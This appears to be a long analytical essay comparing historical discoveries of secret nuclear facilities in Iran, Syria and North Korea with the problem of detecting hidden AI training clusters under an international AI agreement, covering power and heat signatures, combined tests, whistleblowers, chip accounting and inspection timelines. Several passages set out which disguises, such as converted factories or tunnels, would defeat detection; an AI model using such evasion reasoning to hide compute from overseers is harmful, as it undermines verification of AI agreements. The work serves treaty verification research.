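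A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise this to around 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel. Scott Kemp, who teaches nuclear science at MIT, says in MIT News' *Detecting the threat of nuclear weapons* that a state with enough of either material could assemble a weapon in an office building or even a big kitchen. Searchers therefore look for the plants that make the material.

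### Natanz

Iran began building an enrichment complex near Natanz around 2001, and American intelligence agencies suspected its purpose within about a year. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) quotes a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs, whose sources said that analysts had relied on reconnaissance images and information about purchases. According to Hibbs, American officials had given the site's coordinates to the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, about six months earlier. The IAEA's director general confirmed the timing.

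Many accounts instead credit an Iranian dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), which announced the Natanz site in August 2002. The group wrongly called it a fuel production plant, and the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks the group was passing on a leak. In *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (2007), he credits Corey Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security, with the first correct public identification, in December 2002.

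The pits Iran dug for the underground halls were enormous and easy to see from orbit, but a pit doesn't show what will go in it. Lewis's earlier article cites a book by Ron Suskind, who claims that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran. If Suskind is right, the Americans may well have known that Iran was buying centrifuges before they knew where it would put them.

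The IAEA's director general visited Natanz in February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a larger plant for over 50,000, both still under construction. The secrecy may not have been a violation, because Iran had to declare the plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). During the visit, Iran agreed to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

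### Fordow

Iran built its second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and four days later the United States, Britain and France announced that they had found it, as Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) describes. American officials said they had followed the site for years and that Iran confessed only because it knew they had. Common Dreams (2009) disputes the second claim, arguing that American intelligence did not know why Iran came forward.

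Inspectors arrived in late October. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), they found an almost finished plant for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed. Outside the tunnels stood a building with transformers and water chillers, which data centers also need. Several governments had already given the IAEA detailed design information that matched what the inspectors saw. A satellite can't photograph the layout of a hall inside a mountain, so the information probably came from an informant, stolen documents or a hacked computer.

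It is less clear when construction started. Commercial images show work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran said that the military had dug the tunnels as an emergency shelter and handed them over in the second half of 2007. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* puts the start of the enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007, which would make Iran's date slightly too late. The Washington think tank FDD (2019), a strong critic of Iran's government, argues for a start as early as 2002. It relies on an archive that Israel seized in 2018, which includes a photograph, taken in 2004 or earlier, of the plant's support facilities.

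If FDD is right, images of the plant from 2004 and 2005 were on Google Earth before the announcement, but analysts outside government did not recognise it. Even after the announcement, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran* interpreted the early images as showing an ordinary military tunnel. That was reasonable, because Iran's military had hundreds of similar tunnels, according to comments by Brannan, who worked for the same institute, in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009). A state that put an AI cluster in such a tunnel could benefit from the same confusion.

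The mountain over Iran's Fordow plant hid it for a while but did not protect it once others knew where it was. American bombers attacked Fordow and Natanz in June 2025, and Exchange Monitor reports that the head of the IAEA said afterwards that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001. It was designed to produce roughly 25 MW of heat, and the main building was less than 50 metres square. American officials later said that North Korea had helped and the design resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Syria hid the resemblance behind extra walls and a false roof. It also laid pipes to the river so that the reactor would not need a cooling tower.

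American intelligence had seen signs of nuclear cooperation between the two countries for years and had noticed the building, but was not sure of its purpose. The decisive evidence was a set of photographs from inside the building, which American officials received in the spring of 2007. Israeli agents had reportedly copied them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. Israel bombed the building that September, before the reactor started operating.

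Kemp considers plutonium production easier to detect than enrichment, because reactors give off a lot of heat and leak radioactive gases. The reactor at Al Kibar produced neither because it was unfinished. Even at its full power of 25 MW, it would have warmed a river flowing at 600 cubic metres a second by only about 0.01°C once the water had mixed.

The IAEA took samples at the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage, and still found particles of processed uranium. It also examined Syria's purchases. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA concluded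 in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, about ten years after construction began.

### North Korea's enrichment plants

North Korea itself revealed one of its enrichment plants in November 2010, when it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. They told him construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. The plant was in an old fuel factory with a new roof, at a site that foreign analysts photographed regularly. American agencies had suspected a North Korean enrichment program for years, partly because of its purchases, but no outside analyst seems to have publicly identified that building before the visit.

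Hecker and others doubted that North Korea could have built such a plant in 18 months without experience elsewhere, so they suspected a second site. The main candidate is a large hall at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, which satellite images show under construction in about 2002. The Diplomat named it in 2018 and reported that American intelligence had known of it for more than a decade. The evidence from images includes the hall's size, its security wall and a roof where snow did not settle, a sign of warmth inside. Some analysts thought the hall was used to make centrifuge parts instead. In 2024 North Korea published photographs of an enrichment plant whose layout the IAEA considered consistent with Kangson, but no inspector has been inside.

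| Site | Construction began | Outsiders identified it | Confirmation on site | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2001 | About a year later | February 2003 | Over 50,000 centrifuges planned |
| Fordow | 2006–2007, perhaps 2002 | Some time before September 2009 | October 2009 | About 3,000 centrifuges planned |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | June 2008, after the bombing | 25 MW of heat |
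| Yongbyon enrichment plant | April 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010, when Hecker saw it | November 2010, by a visitor | 2,000 centrifuges, by North Korea's account |
| Kangson | About 2002 | Reportedly by 2008; publicly in 2018 | None | Unknown |

### Why centrifuge plants are so hard to find

A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. The gas near the middle contains a little more uranium-235, and pipes carry it to the next machine. The cylinder spins in a vacuum on very low-friction bearings, so keeping it at full speed takes little power.

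Older plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Compressors have to repressurize the gas at every barrier, which takes a great deal of electricity that ends up as heat.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's average power is

power = SWU a year × energy per SWU ÷ 8,760 hours

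Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Diffusion uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and early centrifuges used perhaps 200. A plant making one bomb's worth a year would therefore draw about 1.4 MW with diffusion. With centrifuges it would draw 0.1 MW, the same as a cluster of 100 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container.

None of the sources on the four cases gives a power reading. The figures for Natanz and Fordow in the next table are therefore based on a generous estimate of 100 W per centrifuge, including its share of cooling and ventilation.

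| Site | Approximate electrical load |
|---|---|
| Fordow, 3,000 centrifuges | 0.3 MW |
| Natanz, 50,000 centrifuges | 5 MW |
| Argentina's diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, as planned | 5.5 MW |
| Small AI cluster | 10 MW |
| Large AI cluster | 100 MW |
| Very large AI cluster | 1,000 MW |
| France's Georges Besse diffusion plant at full capacity | 3,000 MW |

Even a 10 MW AI cluster would use about twice as much electricity as Natanz at its full planned size, and more than 30 times as much as Fordow. Their heat output differs by the same factors. *Uranium Signatures* suggests that infrared sensors could detect a warming of 0.1°C in a modest-sized river. Fordow's heat could warm only a stream of less than 1 cubic metre a second by that much, while a 100 MW cluster could warm a river of 240 cubic metres a second by the same amount.

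High electricity use does not guarantee discovery, though. Argentina built Pilcaniyeu in secret from 1978, and its announcement of the plant in 1983 surprised American intelligence. The plant would have drawn well under 10 MW, the level below which satellite detection of AI clusters becomes doubtful.

The closest nuclear counterpart to a 100 MW cluster is probably the plant at Tarmiya, where Iraq planned to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. A buried cable supplied the plant from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away, and there was no security fence to attract attention. American intelligence did not identify the plant before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors learned its purpose afterwards, with help from a defector. Iraq had only a few of the magnets running, so the plant never drew close to 150 MW, and satellites are much better now. Still, the case shows that a state can disguise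 the power supply of a very large plant.

### What the inspectors have to work with

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count and weigh it and seal containers. This works well for declared sites. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the removal of the most sensitive material. He finds no comparably thorough process for secret sites. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* draws the same contrast between declared stocks, which inspectors can verify with high confidence, and secret production.

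One of the inspectors' best tools is environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the uranium in particles too small to see. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran but denied testing them there with uranium, and at first refused to allow sampling. By the time inspectors took samples in August 2003, Iran had renovated much of the building, but the laboratory still found enriched uranium. Inspectors had also noticed that a cylinder of imported uranium gas was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kg, but later admitted using the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye.

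Sampling from a distance is much less developed. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposes looking for the plants that prepare uranium gas for centrifuges, because they may release more detectable dust than the centrifuges do. He has also suggested placing cheap sensors, like small weather stations, around a country and using wind data to trace any dust to its source. But Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, concludes that nobody has deployed a robust system, for reasons that include cost, weak detectors and simple countermeasures. He expects long-term verification to depend on other methods.

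The IAEA began using satellite images only in the 1990s. As with data centers, the images are most useful for monitoring sites that are already known. Wasil and colleagues give the example of the Open Nuclear Network, a private group that used commercial images to show new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site.

Suppliers are another source of leads. Since the 1970s, a group of exporting countries has agreed to check buyers of nuclear equipment, and it extended the rules to many dual-use goods after Iraq's program came to light. These controls slow programs down, and attempts to evade them leave evidence. In October 2003, for example, Western agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons program two months later. The controls are weaker against a state that makes its own equipment. Research on centrifuge development in twenty countries, summarised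 by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.

Inspectors who suspect a secret site can request a special inspection under a comprehensive agreement, but Baker finds that the IAEA rarely does so without credible evidence of a violation. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, after American satellite images showed two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria.

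The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 in response to Iraq, gives inspectors more routine access. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear industry, including centrifuge factories, and inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else. Baker knows of no state that built a secret plant while applying the protocol, but he considers it nearly untested against such a plant. Iran signed it in December 2003, according to the IAEA (2004), and stopped applying it in early 2006, around the time that work at Fordow resumed. Even where the protocol applies, the IAEA is slow to reach certainty. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

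### How far the comparison with AI holds

The search for AI clusters has two clear advantages over the search for centrifuge plants. Clusters give off much more heat, and they depend on chips that very few companies can make. A state can build centrifuges from widely available metals and motors, but it can't secretly build a chipmaker like TSMC. Baker likewise notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than uranium's. Supplier controls might therefore work better for AI than they have for centrifuges, at least for chips that factories have not yet sold.

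Unlike work with uranium, computing leaves no residue. Iran renovated Kalaye and Syria bulldozed Al Kibar, but uranium remained at both sites. If the owner of a secret cluster removed the chips before an inspection, inspectors might find racks, cables and oversized cooling equipment, but no trace like a particle of enriched uranium to show what the owner had done there.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while no equivalent method exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system. This is a serious problem for rules about what a model can do, but less serious for the search for clusters, because electricity and heat can also be physically measured. However, a measurement of 100 MW fits a lawful data center as well as a secret one.

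Nuclear inspectors have less trouble telling illicit sites from innocent look-alikes. The world has only a few dozen enrichment plants, and Baker points out that states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, so finding an undeclared one is strong evidence of a violation. There are thousands of data centers, and many owners keep quiet about them for commercial reasons, so an analyst would learn much less from finding an unannounced one.

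AI clusters can also be quicker to build and use than nuclear plants. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, and a training run could take another 100, for a total of just over seven months. Outsiders took longer than that to confirm each of the plants described here. Searchers have more time to find a nuclear plant, because a state usually needs years to build one and then months or years to produce enough material. A secret AI project that needed a new tunnel or its own power plant would be slower, but one that converted an existing factory might not be.

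Baker is fairly optimistic about AI treaties. He argues that states could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if they developed secure ways to inspect chips and started with a limited system that they could expand. But most of that system would check chips whose locations inspectors already knew. His nuclear cases give much less reason to expect outsiders to find a hidden cluster by themselves.

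### The part played by people

Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and the agency's routine methods did not provide the main lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Kemp similarly credits traditional intelligence, rather than IAEA inspections, with the most powerful insights into Iran's program.

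Inside information was decisive at Al Kibar, where analysts could see the building but needed the photographs to be sure what was inside. It was probably important at Fordow. It may also have been important at Natanz, where analysts seem to have combined images with evidence of purchases, possibly with information from Tinner. North Korea revealed its Yongbyon plant voluntarily. Intelligence agencies also use satellites and intercept messages, and they seldom explain which method came first.

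*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 study that Baker led, ranks its methods for AI in a similar way. Its six main layers of verification include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, and it treats satellite images as a supplement. But it describes the effectiveness of all three human methods as unclear. The nuclear cases do little to settle this, since nobody knows how many secret projects had no informant.

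### The plants nobody found

The known cases suggest a typical delay of one to six years before discovery, but they include only plants that were eventually found, so we can't use them to estimate the chance that a secret plant will be found. Suppose states had built ten secret plants, and outsiders had found five of them after an average of three years. The historical record would show a three-year delay and no failures, even though the other five plants were still secret.

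Baker acknowledges this problem and gives two reasons to think that few successful weapons programs remain secret. First, states often want others to know about their weapons, because an unknown weapon deters nobody and brings no prestige. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. Second, new leaders may reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa and Brazil, and a government whose incentives change may disclose its own secret program, as Libya's did.

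These arguments are more convincing for finished weapons than for the plants used to make them. North Korea publicised its nuclear tests from 2006 but did not show anyone an enrichment plant until 2010. A small plant that a state abandoned early might never become public.

They are even weaker for AI. A government might get most of the benefit of a secret cluster by using its models for cyberattacks or weapons research without revealing that the models exist. It might also fear that an announcement would provoke an attack on the cluster. Researchers have had several decades to learn about old nuclear programs from defectors, archives and changes of government, while clusters large enough to matter have existed for only a few years. If a state had already hidden one, the lack of any public record of the cluster would not be surprising.

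## From a suspicious site to a confirmed one

Outsiders rarely have a single clue that proves a building contains an AI cluster, so they have to combine several weak ones. This works very well if the clues are misleading for different reasons, but badly if one disguise, or one common kind of building, can make them all misleading.

### Two tests on 10,000 sites

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites that could hold a large cluster, and five of them do. An analyst's check of satellite pictures flags 95% of real clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites:

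5 × 0.95 = 4.75 clusters

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 other sites

Only about one flagged site in 22 is a cluster. Now suppose investigators apply a second test to the flagged sites, with the same error rates but with mistakes unrelated to those of the first:

4.75 × 0.95 ≈ 4.5 clusters

100 × 0.01 = 1 other site

A site that both tests flag has an 82% chance of being a cluster.

Requiring both tests to agree raises the risk of missing a cluster, though. The chance that both flag all five clusters is only 60%. A government mainly worried about missing a cluster could apply both tests to every site and follow up any that either test flags. Its list would have a 99% chance of including all five clusters, but it would also include about 200 innocent sites.

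Nobody seems to have published error rates like these for AI clusters, and investigators wouldn't know how many clusters there were to find. If there were only one, a site that both tests flagged would have a 47% chance of being it, and if there were none, every flagged site would be a false positive.

### When one disguise defeats both tests

Suppose three of the five owners hide their clusters in working factories, and neither test can distinguish these from other factories. Each test then flags a disguised cluster only 1% of the time, so requiring both tests to flag a site will almost certainly miss all three. Following up every site that either test flags barely helps, because that list still contains only about two of the five clusters.

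Innocent look-alikes cause the opposite problem. Suppose 50 of the first test's 100 false alarms are cryptocurrency mines, which the second test also can't distinguish from AI clusters. Nearly all the mines then stay on the list, and a site that both tests flag has only a 9% chance of being a cluster.

| Tests | Clusters flagged | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 4.75 | 100 |
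| Both tests, unrelated mistakes | 4.5 | 1 |
| Both tests, three clusters disguised as factories | 1.8 | 1 |
| Both tests, half the first false alarms are mines | 4.5 | 48 |

Cooling equipment, heat and electricity use probably share weaknesses as evidence, because all three depend on the same energy. A busy smelter could explain all of them. Delivery records and staff reports are more independent, since a smelter has no reason to order AI chips and its electricians would not see racks of them.

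MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that combining several detection methods makes it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That is plausible if the methods fail independently, but an owner planning a secret project would look for a disguise that defeats several at once. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* is more cautious, finding that no single method rules out a cluster on the seabed but that layering methods makes such a cluster substantially harder to hide.

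Repeating the same test can also help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes tests that check each 300-second window of a monitored site's power readings for signs of training. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a site that does no training would set off about three alarms a day. Even the best-concealed training runs in the study set off alarms at several times that rate. After a day, a rule based on the number of alarms wrongly flagged only 2 of 2,000 runs without training. However, repetition only averages out random errors, so it won't help if some other job always looks like training.

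### From a wide search to an inspection

A search can sensibly start with methods that cover many sites cheaply without alerting the owners, and save intrusive ones for the few sites that remain. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest satellite images as a first filter for clusters of about 10 MW or more. Analysts can then get sharper images of the flagged sites, and thermal images to check whether the cooling is running. After that, more images add little, and investigators need records.

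Suppliers know what equipment they delivered to a building, but satellite images can't show it once the roof is on. Baker and colleagues would use suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a program under which the US State Department checks buyers of American defence equipment before granting a licence and again after shipment. Under a similar program for AI chips, an official could visit the delivery address to check whether the chips were there.

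People who work on a site may also know what it is for. Baker and colleagues list builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers' employees, and finance and legal staff among the people who could reveal an undeclared cluster. They suggest that states regularly send relevant employees to an office that the other side controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so an employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

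Wasil and colleagues favour financial rewards for whistleblowers, like those of the American securities regulator, which pays them 10–30% of the resulting penalties. It paid $83 million to three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could encourage false accusations, and suggest paying only after independent confirmation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses more confidence than Baker and colleagues that whistleblower programs and interviews would work. One problem is that a leak could take too long. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4. If each member of a secret project that size had a 0.1% chance a year of revealing it, the chance of a leak within nine months would be only about 19%. If AI takes over more of the engineering, even fewer people will know about such a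 project.

If the suspicion remains, investigators can ask the owner or its government for an explanation. An honest owner can often settle the matter quickly, for instance by showing what the building produces. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research in favour of a permanent commission of experts to handle such questions. But asking also warns a guilty owner, who could then move the hardware. The 157 Vera Rubin racks that match 100,000 H100s would fit into about 20 trucks, at eight racks each. Analysts should therefore arrange frequent pictures of the site before anyone asks.

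An inspection can show directly whether a building contains AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the racks and cooling equipment in large data centers as extremely obvious, so inspectors who got into the right room would probably recognise a cluster within minutes. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors also compare the chips' identifiers with declared inventories and read logs of what the chips had done. Of these checks, only the logs would reveal past training, and the chips would have to be designed to keep them.

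Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice inspections like those that members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand. No member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years, which makes the precedent less encouraging. A suspected state may also refuse an inspection, although Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation.

If the evidence is still ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose more intrusive checks, then temporary pauses of the state's AI clusters, and finally partial penalties. The penalties are meant to deter a state from committing a series of violations that are each too uncertain to punish. During a pause, investigators can be sure that declared clusters have stopped, but a hidden cluster could keep running.

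### Chip totals as an outside check

Investigators can also compare the number of AI chips factories have produced with the number they can account for. Researchers have not traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of these are attributed to China, and the remaining 3.4 million have other owners. Some of those owners are small but known companies, so Koopmanschap and Barten put the number missing at only about a million.

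This is a loose limit on hidden capacity, because a million H100s at 35% utilization could do 10²⁷ operations in 17 days. The figure is also the difference between two large estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the ownership figures, relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. A 5% error in the 20.2 million would be about a million chips, as many as the estimated remainder.

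Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, but the later figure may measure capacity instead, because The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives Epoch's January 2026 total in H100 equivalents. The difference matters because, by Epoch AI's count, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips would have the capacity of about 2.3 million H100s.

A million isn't a firm upper limit either, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. A company with 500,000 chips could keep 50,000 of them in an undeclared building without changing the totals. The recorded owner may also be wrong, since Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. For xAI, Epoch estimates ownership from its own database of data centers, so comparing the estimate with the database could not reveal a missing xAI site.

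Totals become more useful when investigators break them down by buyer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company declared only 25,000 chips but the records showed it had bought 40,000, investigators would know whose buildings, suppliers and staff to examine, though they would still have to find the other 15,000.

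### When a finding comes too late

Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be early as well as reliable, which means that they arrive before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The time left to act is

time left = construction time still visible + training time − time to investigate and respond

Suppose an investigation takes 180 days from the first outside sign: 30 days until the next monthly picture, 60 for closer images and records, 30 for the owner's reply, and 60 to arrange and carry out an inspection. The table applies this timeline to a cluster of 100,000 H100e that starts training as soon as it is finished.

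| Project | Training limit | First sign to end of training | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, built in two years | 10²⁷ operations | 897 days | 717 days |
| New site, built in 122 days | 10²⁷ operations | 289 days | 109 days |
| New site, built in 122 days | 10²⁵ operations | 124 days | 56 days too late |
| Converted factory, no sign until the chips run | 10²⁷ operations | 167 days | 13 days too late |

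The assumption of 180 days is quite optimistic. If the investigation took a year, as even the quickest of the nuclear discoveries did, only the first project would still be unfinished. Smaller clusters are harder to find but leave investigators more time, because they take longer to reach the same limit.

Finding the building after training ends does not recover the model, because even a model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive. A half-trained copy would be enough for the owner to continue training on other chips. A late discovery can still stop the next run and take away chips that the owner needs to use the model on a large scale. It may also deter other states.

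### The cost of being wrong

An investigator who rushes is more likely to accuse an innocent owner. The accusation could expose trade secrets or scare away customers, and pausing the site as a precaution would be expensive. If the equipment at CoreWeave's $3.1 billion site in Virginia lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $50 million of its value. Repeated false alarms would also make governments less willing to accept inspections.

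False alarms have happened in other fields. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but American inspectors found mostly empty tunnels there the following year. That mistake did fairly little harm because the two governments agreed on a visit. Also in 1998, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan with missiles, partly because of a soil sample that officials linked to nerve gas. Many experts later doubted that the factory had any connection with chemical weapons.

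How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do:

minimum probability = cost of a wrong action ÷ (cost of a wrong action + benefit of a right one)

If finding a cluster is worth 30 times what it costs to inspect an innocent site, an inspection is justified when the probability that a site holds a cluster is at least about 3%, so every site the first test flagged would qualify. If bombing an innocent site does ten times as much harm as bombing a real cluster does good, the attacker needs to be 91% sure, so the 82% from two independent tests would not be enough.

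To convince other governments, a government may also have to reveal how it got its evidence. When President Trump posted a picture of a damaged Iranian launch site in 2019, amateur satellite watchers worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. Revealing a leaked delivery record could be worse, because it might identify the person who copied it. Governments can reduce the risk by publishing a commercial satellite picture of the same place, or by asking to inspect several sites at once to avoid revealing which one they suspect.

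### Agreeing not to interfere with satellites

Wasil and colleagues suggest making remote sensing more effective with commitments like those in the START nuclear treaties. The United States and Russia promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to hide weapons in ways that made verification harder. They also exchanged data about their forces.

For AI, such a promise could prohibit blinding satellites with lasers and putting roofs over a large site's cooling equipment. A new roof would then be a violation visible from orbit, and investigators wouldn't have to prove what was under it. States would probably demand exceptions for military sites, and a state that was cheating would have good reason to use them.

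A data exchange would give each side a list of the other's AI data centers, with the location, power and number of chips of each. If this list and ordinary business records explained 9,000 of the 10,000 candidate sites, the first test would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 100. Inspectors would still have to check that the declared sites contained only what their owners had listed.

The main objection to a list of data centers is that an attacker could use it to pick targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. They also consider information about who owns AI chips less sensitive than information about how the owners use them. A state hiding a cluster would leave it off the list, but inspectors who found it would only have to show that its chips were undeclared, not what the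 chips had been computing.
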